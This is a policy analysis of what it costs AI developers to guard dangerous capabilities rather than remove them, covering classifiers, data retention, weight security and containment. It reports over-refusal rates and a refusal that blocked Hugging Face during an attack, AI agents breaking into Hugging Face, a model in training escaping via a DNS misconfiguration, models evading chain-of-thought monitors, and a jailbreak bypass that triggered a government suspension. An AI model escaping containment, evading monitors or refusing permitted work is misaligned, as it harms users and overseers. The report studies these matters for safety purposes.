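Only part of this cost comes from keeping a dangerous ability. A developer would want to monitor any capable model that runs code on its systems, even one with no special skill at hacking. But OpenAI extended the monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools because it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, so the extra monitoring is a cost of that ability. As worded, the rule would also cover customers' work once Astra went on sale, and OpenAI would then be paying to monitor a service it sells.

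### The harmless work that classifiers interrupt

Classifiers also produce false positives. A classifier scores each exchange, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. A stricter setting blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests.

Sharma and colleagues began with a very strict prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version with the same coverage refused about 1.74%. The version that covered only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

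Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the researchers' comparison lists 0.073% for the older system they tested, which makes the drop about a third. The designs without the probe flagged slightly fewer queries, just under 0.04%. The probe on its own also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so using less computing power may mean more false flags for scientists.

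Even if a classifier blocks very few exchanges, nearly all of the blocked ones can be harmless. For example, if ten in every million exchanges are real attempts to get help with a weapon, and the classifier blocks 500 in every million, including all ten, then 98% of the blocked exchanges are harmless.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5's classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and has not published a more exact figure. This is not directly comparable with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries and the classifiers cover far more subjects. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic also chose a stricter setting, deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless so that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made Fable 5's much larger than that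 of any earlier model.

Longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted. If each request had an independent chance *p* of triggering a classifier, a task of *n* requests would be interrupted at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.05%, that is about 10% for 200 requests and 39% for 1,000. In practice the interruptions cluster. On Frontier-Bench, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 42% of calls, but those calls fell in only 26% of the trials. If the flags had been independent, almost every trial with more than a few calls would have had one. Most customers therefore see fewer interruptions than the formula predicts, and customers who work on sensitive subjects see many more.

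Biologists had the most interruptions, because at launch Fable 5 sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Two months later, on August 7, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that an update had cut these fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. The drop was largest for everyday questions, such as what a lab result or a symptom means.

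Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims that the newest cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests than before. Part of the drop comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, though not write attacks that use them.

Interruptions matter most to security teams, who complained of high refusal rates throughout the summer. When Hugging Face was responding to an attack, Anthropic's models refused to help, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Anthropic lost the business when its customer most needed help, and Hugging Face learned that it could manage without Anthropic. The refusal did little to protect the public, since attackers could use the same open-weight model.

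A flagged request does less harm if the customer still gets an answer. Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better than a refusal, and the company can still charge for it. Flags can be more disruptive for software that runs unattended. CloudZero, which helps businesses track cloud spending, warns that a task using Astra through OpenAI's API can stop outright when the safeguards flag it, and says OpenAI concedes this happens to harmless work.

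Neither company has published how many sales it loses to false positives. If customers abandoned one in five of the Fable 5 sessions that fell back, Anthropic would lose up to 1% of sessions, and perhaps a larger share of revenue if those customers were heavy users. False positives could then cost Anthropic at least as much as the computing power for its latest classifiers against weapons.

### Why the developer wants to keep conversations

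A classifier that judges one conversation at a time can miss an attack spread over many. An attacker could divide a forbidden project into forty ordinary questions and ask them over two weeks from several accounts. Each question might look like a student's homework, so the developer would have to store the questions and examine them together to detect the project. Stored conversations also let the developer check who has already used a newly discovered jailbreak, and they help engineers reduce false positives by studying the harmless requests that a classifier flagged.

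When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began keeping all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud services. It promised not to train new models on the data or use it for anything except safety, to log each time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

Storage costs almost nothing, since a million tokens of text takes up only a few megabytes. The expense comes from losing customers who cannot accept the retention rule. Banks, hospitals and law firms may have promised their clients that no outside company will keep their information, and many businesses had bought Anthropic's models on terms under which it stored nothing. Thieves can also target a 30-day archive, and a court can order a company to hand it over. When the ARC Prize Foundation refused to run its private test on Fable 5, Anthropic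 lost only a benchmark score, but a business with the same objection would take its spending elsewhere.

Anthropic changed its data retention rule within three months. With Fable 5.1, it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer-controlled storage system that it began testing in November. Eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until that system was ready. Competition may have contributed to the change, since CloudZero reports that eligible customers can use Astra without OpenAI retaining their data.

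Anthropic describes the new system as just as private as storing nothing and still among the best at preventing misuse. But the system might have more trouble detecting an attacker who spreads requests over several customers' accounts if no single store holds all the requests. The temporary exemption suggests Anthropic thought it could do without some customers' data, at least for a few months. It may have offered the exemption only to companies it already trusted, in which case it gave up little protection.

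### The suspension of June 2026

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government imposed export controls, which are legal limits on what a company may supply to foreigners. It had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past the model's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

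Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and gave no details of the security concern. The order barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

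Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the report with Amazon and the government. It found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had breached only its safety margin and had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but anyone with access to the report and the weaker models could check it. Anthropic also reports that government testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

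The company trained a new classifier anyway, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. On June 26 the government let the company restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the decision to the added safeguards. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1, but customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for those platforms to restore access.

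Fable 5 was unavailable to the public for 18 to 19 days, about 5% of a year. That figure probably overstates Anthropic's lost sales for the year, because customers could switch to Opus 4.8. But Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 at the start of September, twelve weeks after launch, so the suspension took up more than a fifth of the time Fable 5 was its newest public model of this class. Some customers may also have become reluctant to build products on a model that could become unavailable in an afternoon.

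Since the return, the new classifier has flagged more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging, which many more customers do than security research. Anthropic also set up a team to watch for reports of jailbreaks around the clock, started a programme for outside researchers to submit them and promised the government computing power for testing. It is drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so that companies and governments have an agreed basis for deciding when to act. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, advises developers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. Such checks would let a company obey a similar order without cutting off everyone, but it would have to collect more information about its customers.

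Anthropic might have avoided the suspension by keeping advanced hacking skills out of the model's weights, because officials would then have had less reason to worry when someone got past a safeguard. But if Anthropic's tests are right, a small model that nobody had thought of banning could produce the behaviour in the report, so officials who acted on that evidence might also have acted against a model with reduced abilities. They seem to have imposed the ban less because of what the bypass produced than because of what they feared it could produce. Removing the skills would have reduced that fear only if officials believed the removal had worked.

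### Costs that fall with engineering and costs that grow with capability

Engineers have reduced several of these burdens quickly. Within about a year, Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its classifiers against weapons from 23.7% to roughly 1%. It removed most of Fable 5's biology fallbacks in two months. Customer-controlled storage may similarly reduce the burden of retention if large customers accept it. In each case, the engineers' task stayed much the same, such as blocking help with chemical weapons while answering questions about household chemicals.

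Safeguards take more work as models become more capable. Anthropic extended its block from weapons questions to most of biology partly because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. It also expected people who could make money from cyberattacks to put more effort into getting round the safeguards, so it widened the safety margin. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. Each extension also blocks harmless requests that an earlier classifier would have allowed, and engineers then spend months narrowing the block again.

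The cost of monitoring a model's own actions may be harder to reduce. OpenAI relies partly on reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that models of Astra's class could evade these monitors when instructed to in tests. Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall, and OpenAI found no sign that it hid messages inside innocent-looking text. But if models become better at evading monitors, a developer will have to run more powerful investigators on more of the models' work, and the 20% could rise even as each check becomes cheaper.

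Failures also do more damage as models become more capable. A jailbreak of a weak model embarrasses its developer, while a reported bypass of Fable 5 led to a government ban within days of launch. Better classifiers may make such failures less likely, but Anthropic itself thinks no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

Screening for help with biological weapons uses little computing power, so a developer that removed the knowledge instead would only save that small expense and avoid some false positives. Guarding cybersecurity abilities is a much larger burden, because the developer must also monitor the model's own actions, keep a wider safety margin and accept the risk of another suspension. But cybersecurity is also the field in which researchers have the least evidence that a developer could remove the ability without making the model worse at programming.

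## What protecting the model weights and the development process costs

A thief who copies a model's weights does not get the classifiers and access tiers that restrict its use. To run the model without restrictions, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of how its calculations fit together. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, estimated that the computing power cost less than $5 per million tokens for the leading models of the time. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief might be able to work it out from them. A developer cannot take back a stolen or leaked model, and RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked.

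A developer that keeps a dangerous ability has to protect the weights as well as screen its customers. Since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI has also spent heavily on containing models that are still in training. These costs weaken the fifth premise, that guarding an ability costs less than it earns, only if removing the ability would have avoided them.

### Five levels of security

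RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. It defined five security levels based on which attackers each level should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everyone | Multifactor authentication, a log of access to sensitive files |
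| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restrictive software, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
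| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

SL1 and SL2 are mostly good practice for any technology company, and RAND's experts largely agreed on what they should include. But the speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says developers sometimes still store weights on their researchers' own hardware and laptops, which SL2 rules out.

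Research starts to suffer at SL3, which has to stop the company's own employees from stealing the weights. Fewer people are allowed to work with the weights, and they must use software that makes copying difficult. Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

At SL4 a developer can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most sensitive points, and RAND expects much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience. One example is a limit on how much data can leave the data centre. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If a device in the data centre lets out only 10 gigabytes a day, the theft takes 200 days, which gives the developer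 time to notice. That limit still leaves room for the model's answers, because 10 gigabytes of text is roughly 2.5 billion tokens. But a busy service might need a higher limit, which would also make theft faster. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits one of the most useful defences available, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

The experts disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state that made the theft a priority. The measures that would most reduce productivity were the most controversial. A developer can therefore find expert support for stopping at SL3, which is also cheaper than going further.

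### What SL5 would demand of staff, hardware and research

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time and thought a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe what SL5 would involve in a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. They plan for an attack comparable to one by a thousand specialists working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

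Under the draft, a developer trains its models on a network with no outside connection and keeps the weights in enclaves, small isolated areas of that network that run only code the company has tested and signed. Researchers cannot write and run code interactively inside an enclave, as many do every day in ordinary research. They can still run untested code, including experiments an AI model has designed, but only in confined parts of the wider network.

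Each enclave must fit inside one building. To move more data between enclaves than the limit allows, a developer would have to carry it on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They suggest, as a speculative example, that the sites could synchronise training once a day by physical delivery.

The buildings would resemble government facilities for classified work. The draft forbids wireless devices and any windows that safety codes don't require. It calls for shielding against stray radio signals and interlocking doors that stop one person from following another inside. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances could enter the protected areas without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its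 employees well enough against foreign intelligence services without government help.

The draft also requires AI chips that can protect the weights even if an attacker tampers with the chip or controls the rest of the computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not meet this requirement, because some of their protection depends on the computer's ordinary processor, and commercial designs are not intended to stop physical attacks. Manufacturers need years to develop such features, so a developer has to ask for them long before it needs them.

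For that reason, the task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. In effect, a company would pay in advance for the option of high security, just as it pays to run a classifier so that it can sell more widely later.

RAND's more recent *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that a developer could build an SL5 facility with proven technology today, provided the facility only runs finished models. It would have few connections, fixed software and tightly restricted entry. RAND recommends it for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these limits make it unsuitable for general use. It would not help a company train its next model or serve millions of customers.

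No one appears to have published an estimate of how much money SL4 or SL5 would cost a developer. RAND says only that cost and effort rise significantly with each level. The available evidence is about time, and it comes from work that developers have had to slow down or stop.

### Anthropic's security standard

Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. The standard was meant to stop criminal groups and other non-state attackers from stealing the weights. Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls. Two people had to approve access to the weights, and the company began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held them, an early form of the measure RAND places at SL4. But Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard, so ASL-3 did not cover all the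 attackers in RAND's SL3.

The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits Anthropic to the kind of security it already had, and whether the company adopts more expensive security depends partly on what its rivals do. Anthropic still postponed the pretraining of its next model, and one of its two reasons was to protect the weights better.

### OpenAI's controls for Astra

OpenAI's recent spending has gone mainly toward containing its own models. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

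OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, often running code and using tools, and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28 but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The new rules require model-written code to run in a stronger sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what the code can reach. A single compromised program should no longer be enough to get onto the internet. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of accounts with permanent special privileges. In August it applied the strictest requirements to Astra and all other cybersecurity work. Safety research moved to the new environments first, and a significant amount of the cybersecurity work was still waiting to move.

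For Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company encrypts checkpoints, the copies of the weights it saves during training. Employees cannot use a new model until it has passed an evaluation of its behaviour. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to customers' work with Astra and at first gave the most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers.

Of these measures, encryption is aimed most directly at theft. Many of the others stop the model from doing damage, but isolation also keeps attackers out. Thiergart and colleagues note that defences against states overlap substantially with defences against a model that tries to copy itself to outside systems. A developer therefore cannot neatly divide its spending between the two.

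The August changes did not prevent another incident on September 20, when a model in training used a mistake in the setup of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to get limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a research task from producing more output within 35 seconds of an order.

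By November, OpenAI was training frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape containment or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements "slow the pace of model releases" but says they give it more confidence to go ahead. Paperwork is also growing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

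### Why removing one ability may save nothing

A developer does not buy separate security for each dangerous ability. All the abilities are in the same weights, so the most dangerous one determines how well the company has to protect them. The developer would also want some protection for commercial reasons even if the model had no dangerous abilities. If *C*(*L*) is the yearly cost of security level *L*, then

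saving from removing an ability = *C*(highest level needed with it) − *C*(highest level needed without it).

Nobody has published real figures, so suppose SL2 costs 10 a year, SL3 costs 30 and SL4 costs 100. Suppose also that the developer would choose SL2 to protect its business alone, but needs SL3 because of its model's knowledge of biology and SL4 because of the model's hacking skills.

| What the developer removes | Level still needed | Yearly cost | Saving |
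|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | SL4 | 100 | 0 |
| Biology | SL4 | 100 | 0 |
| Hacking skills | SL3 | 30 | 70 |
| Both | SL2 | 10 | 90 |

Removing biology saves 20, but only if the hacking skills are removed too. This weakens the practical case for restraint. Biology is probably the easier subject to filter out, but doing so would barely change the cost of securing a model like Astra, which OpenAI places at Critical only in cybersecurity. Removing the hacking skills could save a great deal, but it might also make the model worse at programming.

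The ability to automate AI research may matter more than either biology or hacking. Thiergart and colleagues describe a company close to fully automating AI research as a primary case for SL5. They expect such a company to earn more from using its models internally than from selling access, and foreign states would have strong reasons to steal the models. Every leading developer wants this ability, and Anthropic considers its own threshold for it already met. If automated research eventually requires SL5, a developer that filtered out both biology and hacking would still have to pay for SL5.

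Developers would also have to guard against commercial theft even if they permanently limited their models' dangerous capabilities. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a rival that stole the weights would get the benefit for almost nothing. Developers also have to protect the methods behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that these are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that an employee can give some of them away in a brief conversation. A company whose methods leaked could lose its technical lead, so it needs to vet staff and watch for insiders regardless of what its model has learned about viruses.

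The level of that commercial minimum is less clear. A company that cares only about its own losses has good reason to defend against industrial spies, whom RAND's SL3 is meant to stop, but less reason to pay for SL4 to prevent harm that would mostly fall on the public. Keeping a dangerous ability therefore probably adds the cost of moving from about SL3 to SL4 or SL5, where RAND expects the larger sacrifices to begin.

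### When a company keeps an unrestrained copy

A developer that sells a filtered model might keep an unfiltered one for its own research or for vetted customers. Thieves would then go after the unfiltered copy, so the developer would need to protect it as well as if it sold that model to everyone.

Restraint could still make the weights cheaper to protect by reducing the number of places that hold dangerous ones. A model on general sale has to be online all the time, which RAND describes as a serious obstacle to isolating it. Every machine that serves Fable 5 to the public also holds the full abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic also sells Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the dangerous weights are presumably in their data centres.

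If the public version lacked the dangerous capability, a developer could serve it from ordinary data centres and run the complete version for a few approved customers in an isolated facility like the one RAND proposed in August. Training with modules would suit this arrangement because the company could keep the sensitive modules at the secure site, though GRAM's developers have tried the method only on small models. The company would still have to train the complete model somewhere, and SL5 is hardest to reach during training. It would also need to be confident that the public version lacked the capability, since otherwise it could be leaving dangerous weights in less secure buildings.

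### Whether crossing a threshold slows a developer down

The required level of security isn't fixed, which is a serious weakness in the argument about shared costs. A developer that crosses a threshold has to move up a level and may have to stop work while it does so. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed work on Astra because its framework required the right safeguards first. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that staff could not proceed with their training runs until the runs met the new requirements, however long that took. If Astra had lacked advanced hacking skills, OpenAI would have had no Critical threshold to meet.

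But several of the delays in 2026 had other causes.

| Delay | What prompted it | Would a model without advanced hacking skills have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face break-in and early signs of Critical ability in Astra | Probably |
| OpenAI's largest run, held until August 28 | The same, and stricter requirements for the model's behaviour | In part |
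| OpenAI's 11-day halt in the autumn | A model in training got round network restrictions | Doubtful |
| OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its instructions | Probably not |
| Anthropic's postponement of pretraining | A precaution about weight protection and behaviour | Doubtful |

The answers in the last column are judgements. The case for restraint is strongest for the Hugging Face break-in, because an agent that could not hack would have been very unlikely to manage it. The September escape relied on a configuration mistake, which a good general programmer might also have found. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is useful in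 almost any long task, and filtering a dangerous subject out of the training data would not remove it.

The cost of such delays is hard to estimate. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, a study of where to build data centres, calculates that opening a 100-megawatt American centre a year late costs more than $500 million over the centre's life. At that rate, two idle weeks would cost about $19 million for every 100 megawatts. OpenAI lost less computing than two idle weeks would imply, because it continued with smaller training runs and kept serving customers.

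Releasing a model late probably costs more. If a rival's next release would end a new model's 12-week lead on a fixed date, a two-week delay would shorten that lead by a sixth. OpenAI evidently worries about this. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company's November proposal for common standards cited the competitive harm from its September pause. Such standards would make rivals accept similar delays, so OpenAI could keep the abilities that cause some of its own delays without falling behind.

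## Cases where developers reduced the capability instead

Developers sometimes keep, or try to keep, part of a dangerous ability out of a model. Anthropic tried this with three Claude Opus models in 2026. In 2025, OpenAI filtered dangerous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, an open-weight model, and in autumn 2026 several Chinese companies reduced the hacking skills of their new models. If developers usually prefer safeguards for commercial reasons, the exceptions should appear where they cannot safeguard an ability, or where safeguarding it costs more than the ability earns.

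### Anthropic's experiment with Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public in April 2026, a week after it limited Mythos Preview to selected partners. During training, Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the new model's cyber capabilities, trying to weaken them while leaving everything else as strong as possible. The company did not describe its method or say whether it worked.

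The scores are consistent with some success. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that the model solved 64.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, up from 53.4% for Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in open-source programs from a brief description, Opus 4.7 scored 73% and Opus 4.6 scored 74%. Anthropic also tests whether a model can turn known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser into a working exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw to do something the software should prevent. Opus 4.7 succeeded in 1.2% of trials and Opus 4.6 in 0.8%. However, Opus 4.7 got part of the way in at least 35% of trials, compared with 23% for Opus 4.6.

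A successful experiment would produce a large gain in programming and little gain in hacking. Measuring how much of that difference came from the experiment would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a second version trained in the ordinary way.

As well as reducing Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities, Anthropic released it with classifiers that block high-risk cyber requests, and invited security professionals to apply for exemptions. The company said it would use what it learned from these safeguards to work towards a broad release of Mythos-class models, so Opus 4.7 was partly a trial of safeguards for models without the reduction. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale less than two months later.

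### How much of the skill came back

With Opus 4.8 in May and Opus 5 in July, Anthropic intentionally left cyber tasks out of training. The models still learned to write and debug software and to work on tasks for hours. The table shows how Anthropic's models did on the Firefox test with safeguards off, using figures from the company's reports on Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Working exploit | At least partial success |
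|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | April | 1.2% | 35.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | May | 8.8% | 68.8% |
| Opus 5 | July | 52.4% | 87.2% |
| Mythos Preview | April | 70.8% | 86.8% |
| Mythos 5 | June | 88.4% | 90.0% |

In a little over three months, the success rate rose more than fortyfold across three models whose hacking skills Anthropic had tried not to increase. Opus 5 still trailed Mythos 5 but was much closer to it than to Opus 4.7.

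Other tests separate finding a flaw from exploiting it. In OSS-Fuzz, a model searches open-source software for flaws from about 830 starting points, then tries to turn any it finds into attacks. ExploitBench gives a model known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and CyScenarioBench simulates operations with several stages. Anthropic ran all three with its usual safeguards off.

| Test | Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
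|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets on which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| ExploitBench | Complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench | Operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 finds flaws as well as Mythos 5 does but is worse at exploiting them. It produced about a third as many complete exploits as Mythos 5 in OSS-Fuzz, and three-quarters as many in ExploitBench.

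Leaving cyber tasks out of training may not explain the whole gap, because Mythos 5 might be a stronger model overall. But Anthropic found the two models comparable at AI research, and Opus 5 did better on several other tests. Opus 5 is probably worse at writing exploits at least partly because it missed that training.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found an even smaller gap. It had early versions of Opus 5 attack three simulated computer networks. Opus 5 completed one network in eight of ten attempts, about as well as both Mythos models. On a second network, with some basic defences, its best attempt reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but on average it completed fewer steps than the Mythos models. It did not complete the third, an industrial control system that only Mythos Preview has finished. The institute judged Opus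 5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks once they already have access.

The institute builds its test networks with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, and nobody defends them during the test. Breaking through one depends more on planning and persistence than on inventing exploits, and Anthropic trains its models intensively for long tasks. Leaving cyber tasks out of training therefore seems to have slowed the growth of a specialised skill but not of the general skills that a network attack also needs.

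The filtering experiments on small models did not test whether a developer can limit hacking without harming programming. Opus 5 set records in programming without any cyber training, but it also became a capable hacker. Its programming scores therefore show only that omitting cyber tasks does little harm to programming, not how much harm would come from omitting enough training to make the model safe.

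Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8 allow a rough comparison between leaving a capability out of a model and guarding it. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8% of the flaws in CyberGym, about four points below the stronger Mythos Preview, which reproduced 83.1%. With safeguards, Opus 4.8 reproduced 1.0%. For customers who use the model through Anthropic's service, the classifiers therefore accounted for nearly all of the difference from Mythos Preview. The test did not include attempts to get around the classifiers, and anyone who stole the weights would have the model that reproduced 78.8%.

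### What Anthropic gained by leaving cyber tasks out

Anthropic expected Opus 5's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, and the share of flagged calls on Frontier-Bench fell by a similar proportion. Fewer interruptions are worth money, so restraint seems to have brought a commercial benefit.

Much of the reduction has another cause, a looser rule on searching for software flaws. Anthropic lets every Opus 5 customer look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Its classifiers still block penetration testing, writing exploits, and searching for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software. Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, so its weaker abilities can't be the reason for the looser rule. Anthropic's stated reason is that finding bugs is a core part of developing secure software.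 In September it applied the same rule to Fable 5.1, a model with the full abilities. A developer can therefore get some of this benefit by choosing better what its classifiers block, without limiting the model itself.

Opus 5 has other advantages for customers. Anthropic required general users of Fable 5 to let it keep their data, but doesn't require this for Opus 5. It applied roughly the same biology safeguards as to Opus 4.8, and in July it called Opus 5 its most capable generally available model for scientific research, even though Mythos 5 was stronger at long biology projects. Scientists whose work was blocked by Fable 5's classifiers were better off with Opus 5, although it was the weaker model. Anthropic could offer these terms because it judged that Opus 5 did not advance dangerous abilities beyond what its other models already had. It reached that judgement partly because it had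 left out cyber tasks in training, and partly because of the model's unrelated limits in biology.

Although Anthropic limited Opus 5's cyber capabilities, it still built safeguards for the model. It trained cyber classifiers that caught nearly as many harmful requests as Fable 5's, then hired outside companies to attack them. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the test tasks, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. Two other companies completed none.

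A simple condition shows when a developer would prefer a restrained model on commercial grounds. Let *S* be the sales to ordinary customers, *g* the share of those sales that it loses because safeguards interrupt people, *q* the fraction of that loss that restraint avoids, and *V* what the missing skill would have earned. Ignoring other costs, restraint pays when

*q* × *g* × *S* > *V*.

Suppose ordinary customers would spend $1 billion and interruptions would lose the developer 1% of that. If restraint avoided 85% of the loss, it would be worth $8.5 million. If a looser rule on source code accounted for two-thirds of the $8.5 million, restraint would be worth about $2.8 million. The developer would then keep the skill if security customers paid more than that for it. Restraint is clearly the better choice only if interruptions cost much more than this or the skill has hardly any buyers.

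Anthropic did not have to choose between limiting a capability and putting it behind removable safeguards, because it sells several models. Ordinary customers can buy Opus 5, which costs half as much as Fable 5 and has fewer interruptions, and vetted defenders can use Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. Leaving the skill out did little harm to the company, since customers who wanted it could get it from another Anthropic model. None of the three Opus models was Anthropic's most capable at the time, and the company has not announced a similar limit on a Mythos-class model.

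### Models whose weights anyone can download

Berliner Zeitung's *Tencent Hy4*, citing security experts quoted in the South China Morning Post, points out that a developer can no longer enforce its safeguards once it has published a model's weights. Most of the commercial case for removable safeguards then disappears, because the developer cannot lift a restriction for one customer and keep it for another, or charge for vetted access to weights it has already given away. Leaving the ability out also keeps more options open, because the developer can release a version with the ability later but can never recall one.

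OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. It filtered harmful material, particularly hazardous biology, out of the pretraining data, then trained the larger version further to imitate what an attacker might do with the weights. The company concluded that even this version did not reach its High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. That is encouraging, but it is little evidence that the filter worked, because gpt-oss was also weaker than OpenAI's best model. OpenAI reused the filter from GPT-4o, a model it sold through its own service, so at least one developer has both filtered hazardous biology data and used safeguards in the same product.

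Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging app WeChat, released Hy4 on November 4, 2026, and plans to publish the weights later. According to Sunil and Baptista's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* in The Straits Times, the company limited the model's cybersecurity training to defensive material on finding and helping to fix software flaws. It filtered out material on exploit development, penetration testing and reverse engineering (working out how a compiled program functions).

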